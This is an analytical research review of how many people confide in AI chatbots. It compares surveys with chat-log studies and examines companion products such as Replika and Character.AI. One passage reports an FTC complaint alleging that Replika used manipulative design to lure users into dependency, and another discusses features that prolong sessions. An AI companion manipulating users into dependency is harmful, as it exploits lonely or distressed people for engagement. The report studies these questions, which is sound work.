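How often people use AI matters far more. By the same calculation, about 29% of daily users had discussed their feelings with AI in the past six months, compared with about 1% of those who used it a few times a year. Daily users have more opportunities to do so and are probably more comfortable with the technology. Confiding could also make people return more often, as Schiffmann and Kim believe, but a single survey cannot show which habit came first.

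In the AI Security Institute's British survey, about one in eight of those who had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year did so daily. Most people seem to turn to a chatbot occasionally, when they are having a bad week.

### Whether more people confide than before

Survey data cannot yet show whether emotional use is growing as a share of all chatbot use. In August 2024, 33% of American adults told Pew they had used a chatbot, in answer to a slightly different question, and by February 2026 the figure was 49%. If a fifth of users sought emotional support at both dates, the share of all adults doing so would have risen from about 7% to 10% only because more adults used chatbots. Pew's published tables include no earlier figure for emotional support.

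Jessica Dai, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, examined three years of Reddit conversations about AI and told the Post that those about "emotional engagement" with chatbots had increased steadily since ChatGPT's launch. Like the Harvard Business Review rankings, her study measures what people choose to write about. The Post also reported OpenAI data showing that self-expression's share of ChatGPT messages more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9%. OpenAI's August 2026 list of leading topics implies a lower share, and not all self-expression is emotional.

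### Distress and loneliness

Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health (Gawel, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, November 2026). Among users in severe psychological distress, the figure was almost half. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, puts the overall figure at 29.3% of 584 users. It measured distress with a standard 21-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress.

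The percentages refer to people who use generative AI. If half of all adults use it, as in Pew's survey, 29% of users would be about 15% of adults. That is higher than Pew's 10%, but "coping advice or other help" is a broader category than emotional support.

Most people who use AI for support are probably not in severe distress. If 15 users in every 100 were severely distressed, about 7 of them would turn to AI for support, and so would about 22 of the other 85. At that rate, only about 88 of the 584 people would be severely distressed, so "almost half" could easily be off by ten percentage points. Hadar Shoval's result still matters to developers, because the people most likely to ask a chatbot for help are also the ones a bad answer could harm most.

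Gallup found a link with loneliness too. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who did not. In the Elon poll, 29% of the least sociable companion users had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. These findings fit at least three explanations:

- Lonely people look for company and try a chatbot.
- Time spent with a chatbot replaces time with other people and makes users lonelier.
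- Something else, such as illness, night shifts or a move to a new town, causes both.

One of Elon's respondents described the last of these: "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions." More than one explanation may apply, even to the same person.

A survey that questions people only once cannot show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonelier people turn to chatbots, and it could even hide a benefit. Suppose that, on a loneliness scale from 0 to 10, people who take up a chatbot start at 8 while everyone else averages 4. If the chatbot brings them down to 7, a survey taken afterwards will still find them much lonelier than other people. Researchers would need to have measured the same people beforehand to see the improvement. Gallup's researchers make the same point about their own results, and say they cannot tell whether AI companionship adds to human relationships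 or replaces them.

Lonely people also turn to things other than chatbots. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and they rated scrolling about as helpful as spending time with someone in person.

### Whether people think it helps

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for emotional support than think they help. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. For loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt and 19% said they do more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. Around three in ten were unsure in each case.

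Adults under 30 confide in chatbots most, yet 49% of them thought chatbots do more harm than good for lonely people, the highest figure for any age group. They were evenly divided on whether chatbots help or harm people dealing with stress. They may have seen friends rely on chatbots too much, or they may think chatbots can help after a bad day but not with lasting loneliness. Asian Americans were the only ethnic group in which more people said chatbots help with loneliness (37%) than said they hurt (25%).

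Kikuchi and colleagues asked about chatbot users in general, so respondents were giving opinions about other people as much as reporting their own experience. People who describe their own experience mostly report little effect. In a May 2026 Verasight survey, 10% of Americans said using chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said lonelier, 45% said it had made no difference, and 40% had never used one (*For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness*). Three-quarters of those who had used a chatbot noticed no change.

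Pew's February survey produced almost the same result for happiness. Of the American chatbot users Gottfried and colleagues surveyed, 74% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, and 16% said they helped. For relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots helped and 15% said they hurt. But 61% said chatbots helped them be more productive, almost four times the share who said chatbots helped their happiness.

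## Why do the estimates range from 2% to a third?

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The lowest are shares of messages, while the highest are shares of people, usually young people or regular users. Estimates based on messages or conversations still range from about 2% to 15%, and differing definitions explain much of that spread. Errors by the models that classify conversations and by survey respondents matter less, but they make small differences between studies hard to interpret.

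### Counting people instead of messages

If 1,000 people each send a chatbot 20 messages in a week, and 250 of them send an average of 1.5 personal ones, then 25% of people sent a personal message but only 1.9% of all messages were personal.

The same arithmetic works for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, which comes to about 340 million of the 18 billion messages that users sent each week in mid-2025. Those could have come from a quarter of the 700 million weekly users sending about two each, or from a tenth sending about five each. Both are plausible, so the 1.9% is very little help in estimating how many people confide in ChatGPT.

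A share of messages is easily confused with a share of people. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* cites the 1.9% and concludes that "most users treat ChatGPT as a tool, not a friend." That may be true, but a share of messages cannot show what most users do. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* compares the ChatGPT results with a Common Sense survey figure of about one in three teenagers. The survey figure is a share of people rather than messages, and the ChatGPT study excluded everyone under 18.

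Counting conversations instead of messages seems to matter less. Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*. They used OpenAI's sorting instructions but gave each conversation a single label. Self-expression made up 3.9% of conversations, compared with 5% of messages in OpenAI's worldwide figures. The two groups of users differ, but the comparison shows no sign that counting conversations inflates the emotional share.

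### One question under five sets of instructions

A message such as "Should I take the job if my partner hates the city?" can count toward the total under one definition but not under another.

| Instructions | Likely label | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, topic | How-to advice, or relationships and personal reflection | The 1.9%, if labelled as relationships |
| OpenAI, intent | Asking | None of the emotional estimates |
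| Anthropic, 2025 | Interpersonal advice, perhaps also counselling | The 2.9% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Personal guidance, under careers or relationships | The 6% |
| OpenAI, internal document | Probably life advice | Probably the 15% |

None of OpenAI's 24 topic labels is meant for decisions about one's own life. The how-to label is for step-by-step instructions, with sample messages about screensavers, hardwood floors and flat tyres, and the relationships label is for advice on relationships and feelings. The model has to give each message one label, so a message about a life decision isn't counted in the 1.9% if it is labelled as how-to advice.

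A request for help writing to a friend who has stopped speaking to you would also be classified differently. OpenAI's instructions put personal messages under writing. Anthropic's 2025 instructions excluded most writing tasks but specifically kept conversations about a personal letter to a friend, so the model could count the request as interpersonal advice. Under Anthropic's 2026 definition, the request would probably not count, because the person is asking for a letter rather than a view on what to do.

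Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show how much the method matters by sorting the same conversations twice, once with OpenAI's fixed labels and once with software that grouped similar conversations without a list of topics. In India, health made up less than 5% of conversations under OpenAI's label and 8% under the software's grouping. In Brazil, the software produced a cluster called "Self-Reflection & Emotions", which held 5.7% of all conversations and 7.6% of personal ones. OpenAI's labels have no exact equivalent, so a fixed list could scatter such conversations across several topics.

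### Why 2.9% and 6% do not show a doubling

Anthropic's two figures, 2.9% in 2025 and 6% in 2026, measure different behaviour, so they don't show that emotional use of Claude doubled in a year. In 2025 Anthropic looked for what it called "dynamic, personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs", while in 2026 it looked for people asking what they should do.

The 2.9% and 6% figures use different criteria. A widow who tells Claude how quiet the house is, without asking for anything, counts only towards the 2.9%, while a man who asks whether to fix his mortgage rate counts only towards the 6%. Health, careers and personal finance made up 64% of the guidance conversations in Anthropic's 2026 study. Without them, the 6% falls to about 2%.

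Anthropic also changed its method. In 2025 it took a random sample of conversations over two weeks in April and had a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sort them. In 2026 it filtered its sample for unique users and used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filter gives more weight to people who use Claude occasionally, and they may ask for advice more or less often than heavy users. To measure growth, Anthropic would have to apply the same instructions to conversations from both years.

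### Relationship advice on Claude and on ChatGPT

Relationship guidance accounts for about 0.7% of Claude conversations (12% of 6%). The leaked OpenAI document implies a rate of about 7% for ChatGPT, ten times as high, but Faisal says that figure also covers "other interpersonal problems".

The ChatGPT figure is higher because advice of any kind is two and a half times as common in it, and because relationships make up about four times as large a share of that advice. Some of the difference must come from the definitions. "Other interpersonal problems" could include a quarrel with a manager, which Anthropic might count under careers, and Anthropic also had a separate category for parenting.

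But redrawing those boundaries would not close the gap. Even if every guidance conversation outside health and personal finance counted as interpersonal, the Claude figure would rise only to about 3.7%. Either OpenAI defines "life advice" much more broadly than Anthropic defines "personal guidance", or ChatGPT's users ask for such advice more often.

ChatGPT's own figures suggest that definition matters more than audience. The leaked 7% is nearly four times the 1.9% in the published study, although both describe ChatGPT users. That 1.9% is nearly three times Claude's 0.7%, a smaller gap that could reflect Claude's more work-focused audience. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not said when it collected the leaked data, and people may have started asking ChatGPT for more advice since 2025.

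### Who is in the count

The estimate depends on which population is counted, even when the question stays the same. Pew's figure for emotional support is 10% of American adults, 20% of chatbot users and about 30% of chatbot users under 30, and a journalist could accurately report any of the three.

Log studies also leave people out. OpenAI's records exclude teenagers and people who opted out of having their messages used for training. People who opted out would have to be very different from everyone else to change the result much. If they sent a tenth of all messages and wrote about relationships three times as often as other users, including them would raise the 1.9% to only about 2.3%.

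Leaving out companion products creates a bigger difference between surveys and chat records. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and Replika for companionship can tell Pew about both uses, but OpenAI's records don't include her Replika conversations.

Country may matter too. Brazil was the only one of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four countries where emotional conversations formed one of the 15 largest clusters. In the other three, any such cluster must have held less than about 3% of conversations. But Brazil's volunteers were older and more often women than those in India and Pakistan, and all the volunteers came from a website that pays people for small online jobs. The difference may therefore reflect who volunteered more than how Brazilians in general use chatbots.

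### Feelings inside practical requests

A classifier that gives each message only one topic will miss some emotional uses. OpenAI's model, for example, would label an apology email to a boss as personal writing whether the sender was calm or terrified. Anthropic's 2025 study allowed several labels per conversation, and in every emotional category except sexual role-play, most conversations also counted as interpersonal advice.

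Some researchers have measured emotion separately from topic. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT built 25 automatic classifiers, each for one sign, such as loneliness or possible compulsive use. A model labels each sign yes, no or unsure, so a conversation about a tax return can still be labeled as showing loneliness. Some classifiers cover the chatbot's messages, for example whether it calls the user by a pet name.

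*SENSE-7* (2025) drew on users' own accounts of 695 conversations with chatbots. About 44% were requests for information, 30% concerned personal issues and 26% concerned issues at work. People who brought a personal or work issue reported stronger emotions, saw the conversation as more important and wanted more empathy than those who wanted information. The proportions describe study participants and cannot be used to estimate ordinary use, but the study is good evidence that conversations labelled "work" can also involve emotional need.

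Anthropic's check for emotional importance gives a rough idea of how many emotional conversations a list of topics misses. Of the conversations the check flagged, 86% also fell into the study's emotional categories, which covered 2.9% of all conversations. The flagged conversations therefore made up at most about 3.4% of the total (2.9 divided by 0.86), and those the categories missed made up at most about 0.5%.

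The true share is probably higher than that 3.4% ceiling, though nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic had already removed content-creation tasks, including cover letters, which can matter a great deal to the person writing them. The model also had only the typed text to go on, so it could miss feelings people didn't express.

Counting every sign of feeling would overstate how often people confide in chatbots. Someone who swears at a broken formula is expressing emotion but isn't confiding in the chatbot. Researchers at the University of Oxford are studying how people feel while using Claude, based on about 250,000 conversations. Their early results, reported in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), suggest that absorption, frustration and enjoyment follow much the same patterns as in ordinary web browsing.

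### How well the sorters agree with people

Chatterji and colleagues tested their sorter on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The people who labelled these by topic agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If two people would agree on 20% of conversations by chance, a kappa of 0.46 means they agreed on about 57%.

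We can't expect a model to identify a conversation's topic reliably when people disagree this often about what it is. The test was also too small to reveal much about emotional messages, because at a rate of 1.9%, only about three of the 149 conversations would have been about relationships or personal reflection.

Anthropic's sorter matched its human raters on the type of emotional conversation 84% of the time, but the test used only 100 conversations, so that figure could be off by about seven percentage points. It did better at recognising content creation, at 94%. A separate Anthropic tool that rates mood agreed with human labels on 92% of film reviews, but on only 68% of tweets, where it had to choose between positive, negative and neutral. The highest known score on the same kind of test is 73%, so the difficulty of the task explains much of the low score.

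WildChat may be a poor test dataset. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that it overstated programming by four to seven times compared with their own sample. When Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations in 2026, they first tried their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had distorted the answers.

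A sorter can also find things that are not in the conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a model that must state every user's attitude to running. The model might record that a person who asks for book recommendations dislikes running and prefers sitting down. A question about each user's emotional needs could produce the same kind of error. The main studies reduce this risk by letting the model answer "other", and OpenAI's instructions also allow "unclear".

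Errors in sorting messages add some uncertainty. In OpenAI's worldwide figures, about 8% of messages fell under "other" or "unknown", compared with 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. If a fifth of those unsorted messages were really personal, the 1.9% would become 3.5%. Sorting errors could plausibly double the lowest estimates, but could not bring them close to a third.

### What people tell interviewers

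Surveys can underestimate or overestimate how often people confide in chatbots. Some people will be too embarrassed to admit it, especially if they tell the chatbot things they would tell nobody else. Others will forget a short exchange from months ago. But people also tend to remember an unusual conversation on a bad night better than routine requests for recipes, and may report it as something they do regularly.

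The word "companion" is also vague. A student who keeps a chatbot open all evening while revising might call it a companion without ever telling it anything private, while someone who talks to one every night about his divorce might reject the word because it suggests a romantic partner. This may partly explain why 33% of the young people in Gallup's survey had used AI as a companion, while only 8% of American chatbot users told Pew they used one for companionship, although Gallup's respondents were also much younger.

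These errors are unlikely to explain the main gap. If half of the 31% of regular users in Britain who reported emotional use had misunderstood the question, about 15% would remain, still eight times the emotional share of ChatGPT messages.

### Which estimate suits which question

Log studies are the right source for a company deciding how much of its testing to devote to emotional conversations, because they measure those conversations' share of use. A health service that wants to know how many people talk to chatbots about their troubles needs a survey, and Pew's is the best for American adults. None of the estimates measures sounding-board use separately, because surveys combine it with emotional support and log studies divide it among several topics.

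| Estimate | What it measures | Source | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | ChatGPT messages labelled as relationships and personal reflection | Chatterji and colleagues | How much ChatGPT traffic is openly about relationships or feelings? |
| 2.9% | Claude conversations driven by emotional needs | Anthropic, 2025 | How often do people use Claude for support or company? |
| About 4% | American volunteers' ChatGPT conversations involving emotional support | Rutgers University | Do independent records agree with the companies' figures? |
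| 6% | Claude conversations asking what to do in one's own life | Anthropic, 2026 | How often do people ask Claude for personal guidance? |
| 15% | ChatGPT conversations seeking life advice, definition unpublished | OpenAI's internal document | How common might advice be under a broad definition? |
| 10% | American adults who use chatbots for emotional support or advice | Pew | How many people in the general public do this? |
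| 20% | American chatbot users who do so | Pew | How common is it among people who already use chatbots? |
| 27% | American internet users with any social, emotional or entertainment use in six months | Elon University | How many people use AI for something other than practical tasks? |
| 31% | Regular users in Britain who seek personal and emotional support | Enock and Margetts | How common is it among people who use chatbots often? |
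| 33% | People in Britain who used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | AI Security Institute | How many people have done it even occasionally? |

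## How do people use products built for companionship?

Usage records from ChatGPT and Claude don't cover companion products such as Replika and Character.AI. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it, yet its maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Much of what people do on Character.AI is closer to interactive fiction than to confiding, although the two often overlap.

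### Replika and the update of February 2023

Replika launched in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, according to *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that roughly half of Replika's users designated their chatbot as a romantic partner. The same paper describes research in which users turned to Replika for comfort when distressed and for encouragement at other times. Some also felt that it had needs and emotions that they had to look after.

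In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Luka removed romantic and sexual conversation from its chatbot Replika without warning users. One user quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025) compared the change to being in love with someone who then "got a damn lobotomy". Luka later restored some erotic role-play for paying users.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares Reddit posts from before and after the update. Afterwards, users asked for refunds more often, as customers do when any product gets worse. They also wrote more about sadness and loss, which is a rare response to a worse product, and used more terms related to mental health problems.

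The update is useful evidence because users did not choose it, so something in their own lives is unlikely to explain the sudden change in their posts. But like the Harvard Business Review rankings, this evidence comes from people who chose to post, so we can't tell from it how common the reaction was. Some users may also have missed the sexual content more than the companion.

In a survey, the same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion, compared with losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant, car or pet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users expected to be no more disappointed over the companion than over the other things, but expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and less only than a pet. Expected grief can differ from real grief, but the answers suggest that users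 who lose a companion feel more than annoyance at a lost feature.

The full research covers 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). It also covers the launch of GPT-5, which upset some ChatGPT users, though the Replika change produced stronger signs of loss.

### Character.AI's users and finances

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have made, or create their own by giving them a name, a personality and rules of behaviour. The newest figures come from a sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed with the bankruptcy court. Adams put active users at about 12 million a month and their average time at about 120 minutes a day (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

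An earlier chief executive had reported 20 million users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day on the app, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That was more than Instagram's 70 minutes and close to YouTube's 84. If both executives' figures are right, the number of users fell by 40% while the average time rose by half. This could happen without anyone spending longer on the app, because the average rises when light users leave. But the two executives may have measured time differently. Apptopia's *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* had already reported more than two hours a day.

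Restrictions on teenagers may explain some of the fall. In October 2025 the company said it would limit users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, and ban them from open-ended chat from 25 November (Sacra's *Character.AI*). Families had sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, and the company settled several of these cases in 2026. It is unclear from the declaration whether Adams's figures date from before or after the ban.

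Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its finances by then looked like this:

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions (August 2026) | $2.8 million |
| Advertising (August 2026) | $2.5 million |
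| Computing (average, January to August 2026) | About $7 million |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million |

PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts total computing costs for the eight months at $56.1 million. Each month, computing alone therefore cost about 58 cents per active user, while revenue was about 44 cents per user. At the $9.99 a month that Character.AI charged in 2025, monthly subscription revenue of $2.8 million would come from about 280,000 people, or just over 2% of users.

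Character.ai will probably survive under a new owner. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, about six months of revenue. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) also states that the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer to the buyer. The bankruptcy court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

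### What people do on Character.AI

The most detailed evidence comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. They were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, so the sample leaves out people who tried it once. About three-quarters of participants were 35 or younger, and almost 60% were in a romantic relationship.

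Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, rather than entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words.

The same person can truthfully answer the two questions differently. A man who opens the app for an adventure story and has grown fond of the wizard in it would choose entertainment but also call the wizard a friend. The first question misses such secondary motives, and the second may exaggerate them, because people describing a fictional character often describe its role in the story. The 11.8% is the better estimate of how many people came mainly for company, and the 51% shows how many found at least some company.

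The donated chats contain 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about 100 messages per session. Emotional or social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play in 68%, so at least 48% contained both. A message like "I'm scared, stay with me" is hard for a model to classify because the user may be frightened or may be writing a character's line, so some of the support counted here was probably part of a story.

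Participants also chose which chats to donate, and two published figures conflict. Zhang and colleagues report at least one companionship conversation for 92.9% of all donors, but for only 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use. Both figures could be true only if at least 86% of donors had named companionship as their main use, compared with 11.8% of the full sample. The transcripts are therefore more useful for showing what people talk about than for measuring how common each topic is.

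Among the conversations in which people disclosed the most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

### Companionship use and well-being

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. They then used regression to estimate how well-being differed with one factor while holding others constant. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27). Those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used them as intensively (−0.48).

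The gap between the two groups was wider among intensive users. For most people, greater intensity was associated with a gain of 0.30 in well-being. For companionship users, a further −0.31 cancelled that gain, so they reported about the same well-being however intensively they used chatbots. This pattern also disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead of their stated main reason.

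Companionship users who disclosed more about themselves did report lower well-being, but again only when companionship use was measured by users' stated reasons for using the chatbot. People who already feel bad have more to disclose, so the chatbot need not be the cause.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main use. Well-being was also more strongly related to the number of close ties than to companionship use. Like Gallup's one-off survey, this one cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first.

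Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Users who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those most engaged at follow-up spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The effects attributed to this chain were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation. Earlier engagement had no significant direct link with later well-being.

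The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they couldn't tell which changed first. For example, someone who lost a job that spring might have stayed at home, felt worse and talked to chatbots more, in any order. The results are consistent with chatbots displacing human company, but they don't establish it.

### How long people stay

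About 25% of respondents (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI by the follow-up. The true rate is probably higher, because almost two-thirds of the original participants did not answer and people who have left an app have less reason to complete a survey about it.

This survey is a rare direct test of whether emotional use makes people more likely to keep using chatbots. Neither using chatbots for companionship at the start nor telling them personal things predicted who would still be using them a year later, but intensity of use did. If an average user had a 75% chance of staying, someone one standard deviation more intensive had a chance of about 86%. Companionship users who stayed tended to use chatbots more intensively later, so companionship may increase how intensively people use chatbots without making them less likely to quit. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect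 on quitting.

Even on this platform, many people described chatbots in practical terms. At follow-up, 42.3% of the 331 people who continued described chatbots as a supportive companion, and 40.5% described them as a tool, assistant or system.

### Design features that prolong sessions

Schiffmann and Kim's argument about retention implies that memory and personalisation could give people a reason to stay. Zhang and colleagues mention both features in their follow-up study, along with replies that encourage further conversation, but did not test them separately. In late 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission received a complaint alleging that Replika used manipulative design to lure people into dependency. The complaint does not measure how much any feature lengthens a session.

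The best measurement is still the small one from Xiaoice, whose topic suggestions added half a turn to the average chat. Learning more would require a company to switch a feature off for a random group of users and publish the result.

A company's reasons for lengthening sessions depend on how it earns money. Companies earn more from advertising when people chat longer, and Character.AI's monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026. But a chatbot has to generate each reply, while a video app can show the same film to many viewers. A subscriber who chats for six hours a day therefore costs far more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes, though both pay $9.99.

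### Role-play on OpenRouter

Role-play also makes up a large share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from developers and individual users to hundreds of AI models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenRouter and a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and programming for 15% to 20%.

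These models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so role-play on them made up roughly a sixth of all tokens. Across all models, programming had grown from about 11% of tokens early in the year to more than 50%.

The 52% does not describe the public, for several reasons:

- **Different users.** Someone who uses the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude app does not appear in OpenRouter's data. The service attracts developers and enthusiasts.
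- **Different models.** Open-weight models often have weaker content filters, so people who want adult or violent fiction have a particular reason to choose them.
- **Tokens instead of people.** A chat app normally sends the earlier conversation to the model again with each new message. If every exchange adds 200 tokens, a 50-exchange story uses about 255,000 tokens, while 50 separate questions of the same length use 10,000.
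- **A rough label.** OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which in a role-play app may be little more than the character's description.

Nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labeled as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that people use the models more for structured games and characters than for casual chat. People can still confide in a character during a game, but these labels are poor evidence that they do.

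OpenRouter's figures on returning users also give little support to the idea that people are more likely to keep using a chatbot for personal reasons. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, and more than 80% of Claude use was for programming and technology. DeepSeek's models, used mainly for role-play and casual chat, had no such stable group, though some users left and came back. However, these figures track models rather than apps, and a person could keep the same character for a year while switching the model behind it every month.

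### Companion products and general assistants compared

More people probably talk about their feelings with general assistants than with any single companion product. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companions, Video Generators and Coding Tools Spawn a New App Boom*. That is 75 times Character.AI's 12 million monthly users, and the real gap is wider because a monthly count includes people who don't visit every week. If only one in twenty ChatGPT users confided in it, that would be 45 million people, almost four times Character.AI's total.

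Companion products stand out for how much time each person spends on them. But even if all 12 million Character.AI users spent two hours a day on it, ChatGPT's weekly users would match their total time by averaging about a minute and a half a day each.

Companion products look larger when measured by messages. If 4 million people used Character.AI each day and each sent one message a minute for two hours, they would send about 3.4 billion messages a week. That is ten times the number of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection in mid-2025, so leaving out companion products could make the emotional share of all chatbot messages look much too low. But even if every one of those Character.AI messages counted as emotional, adding them to ChatGPT's 18 billion a week would raise the combined share only to about 17%. Other companion apps would raise it further, and ChatGPT's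 growth since mid-2025 would lower it.

PYMNTS reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. That is about $50 million a month for the whole category. OpenAI would earn as much from 2.5 million subscribers paying $20 a month, long the price of ChatGPT's standard paid plan. That many subscribers would be fewer than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

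### Hidden demand or a hobby like gaming

Supporters of Schiffmann's prediction can cite this intense use as a sign of what many more people will want. Revenue has grown quickly, and some Replika users mourned a software update. Character.AI failed mainly because it was expensive to run and faced lawsuits, neither of which shows that people disliked it. It also turned away teenagers who wanted to use it, so demand may be larger than its current audience. If computing gets cheaper, a similar product could make money from the same users.

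Others see using companion products as a hobby like gaming, in which people spend long hours but few pay. Character.AI's maker called it an "entertainment platform" in court, and most of its surveyed users did not come mainly for company. Games dominate role-play on OpenRouter. In the Elon poll, only about 5% of American internet users had used AI for role-play in the past six months. Gaming is a huge industry, so the comparison doesn't make companion products unimportant. But if it is right, the long hours people spend on these products don't show that they are losing interest in AI as a productivity tool.

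The gaming comparison currently fits Character.AI better than Replika, because so many Replika users chose a romantic partner and some grieved when Luka changed the app. Character.AI's user numbers seem to have fallen while spending on companion apps rose, which looks more like a committed audience paying more than a habit spreading through the population. Recent counts of adults using a companion app for the first time would be a better measure of wider demand than average minutes per day.

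## How do people who came for tasks end up confiding?

Practical requests often come with a personal story. Someone who wants help with a tense email to a colleague has to describe the quarrel, and the chatbot may respond to the quarrel as well as the email. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support from AI commonly begins this way, in general-purpose assistants, and that the usual picture of a lonely person looking for a companion is wrong.

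In experiments, people who talk to a chatbot about something personal become more willing to do it again. But there is much less evidence that most people who use chatbots for tasks gradually start confiding in them. OpenAI and MIT followed heavy users' conversations for up to three months and found no general shift towards confiding.

### From a request to a confidence

Shi and colleagues' review describes people moving from tasks to confiding in small steps. Suppose a patient asks for a list of questions to take to her doctor and mentions that she is frightened. The chatbot gives her the questions and some reassurance. The reassurance is better than she expected, so she says more, and the next time she is worried she thinks of the chatbot sooner. The researchers call this last step path dependence, meaning that past choices make the same choice more likely. They compare the whole process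 to a friendship at work, which starts with a shared task and changes when one colleague mentions something private.

Manoli and colleagues interviewed a 37-year-old man who first asked ChatGPT for medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later came to treat it as someone he could confide in. A 23-year-old engineering student began confiding in it after moving to a city where he felt isolated. Both men were going through a hard time, so growing familiarity with the chatbot may explain only part of the change.

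If this account is right, many of the people who confide in chatbots first came for practical help. That fits poorly with Schiffmann's picture of productivity giving way to companionship, because if fewer people asked chatbots for practical help, fewer would end up confiding in them without having planned to.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Manoli and colleagues recruited 101 users of each product through Prolific and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord groups. Everyone had used their chatbot for at least a month. Participants ranked 16 roles that it might play for them, and the researchers averaged the ranks, with 16 as the most important:

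| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

The adviser role ranked third among ChatGPT users and second among Replika users. Practical and personal use easily overlap when people ask for advice, because they don't have to decide first whether they want information or comfort.

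About a third of the 15 ChatGPT users interviewed had found emotional support in a product they used mainly for work or organisation. Many of the others avoided this, either because ChatGPT could not return their feelings or because they feared becoming dependent on it. The reverse was more common, as about half of the 15 Replika users also used it for practical tasks, such as help with their writing or language skills. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and talked to the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

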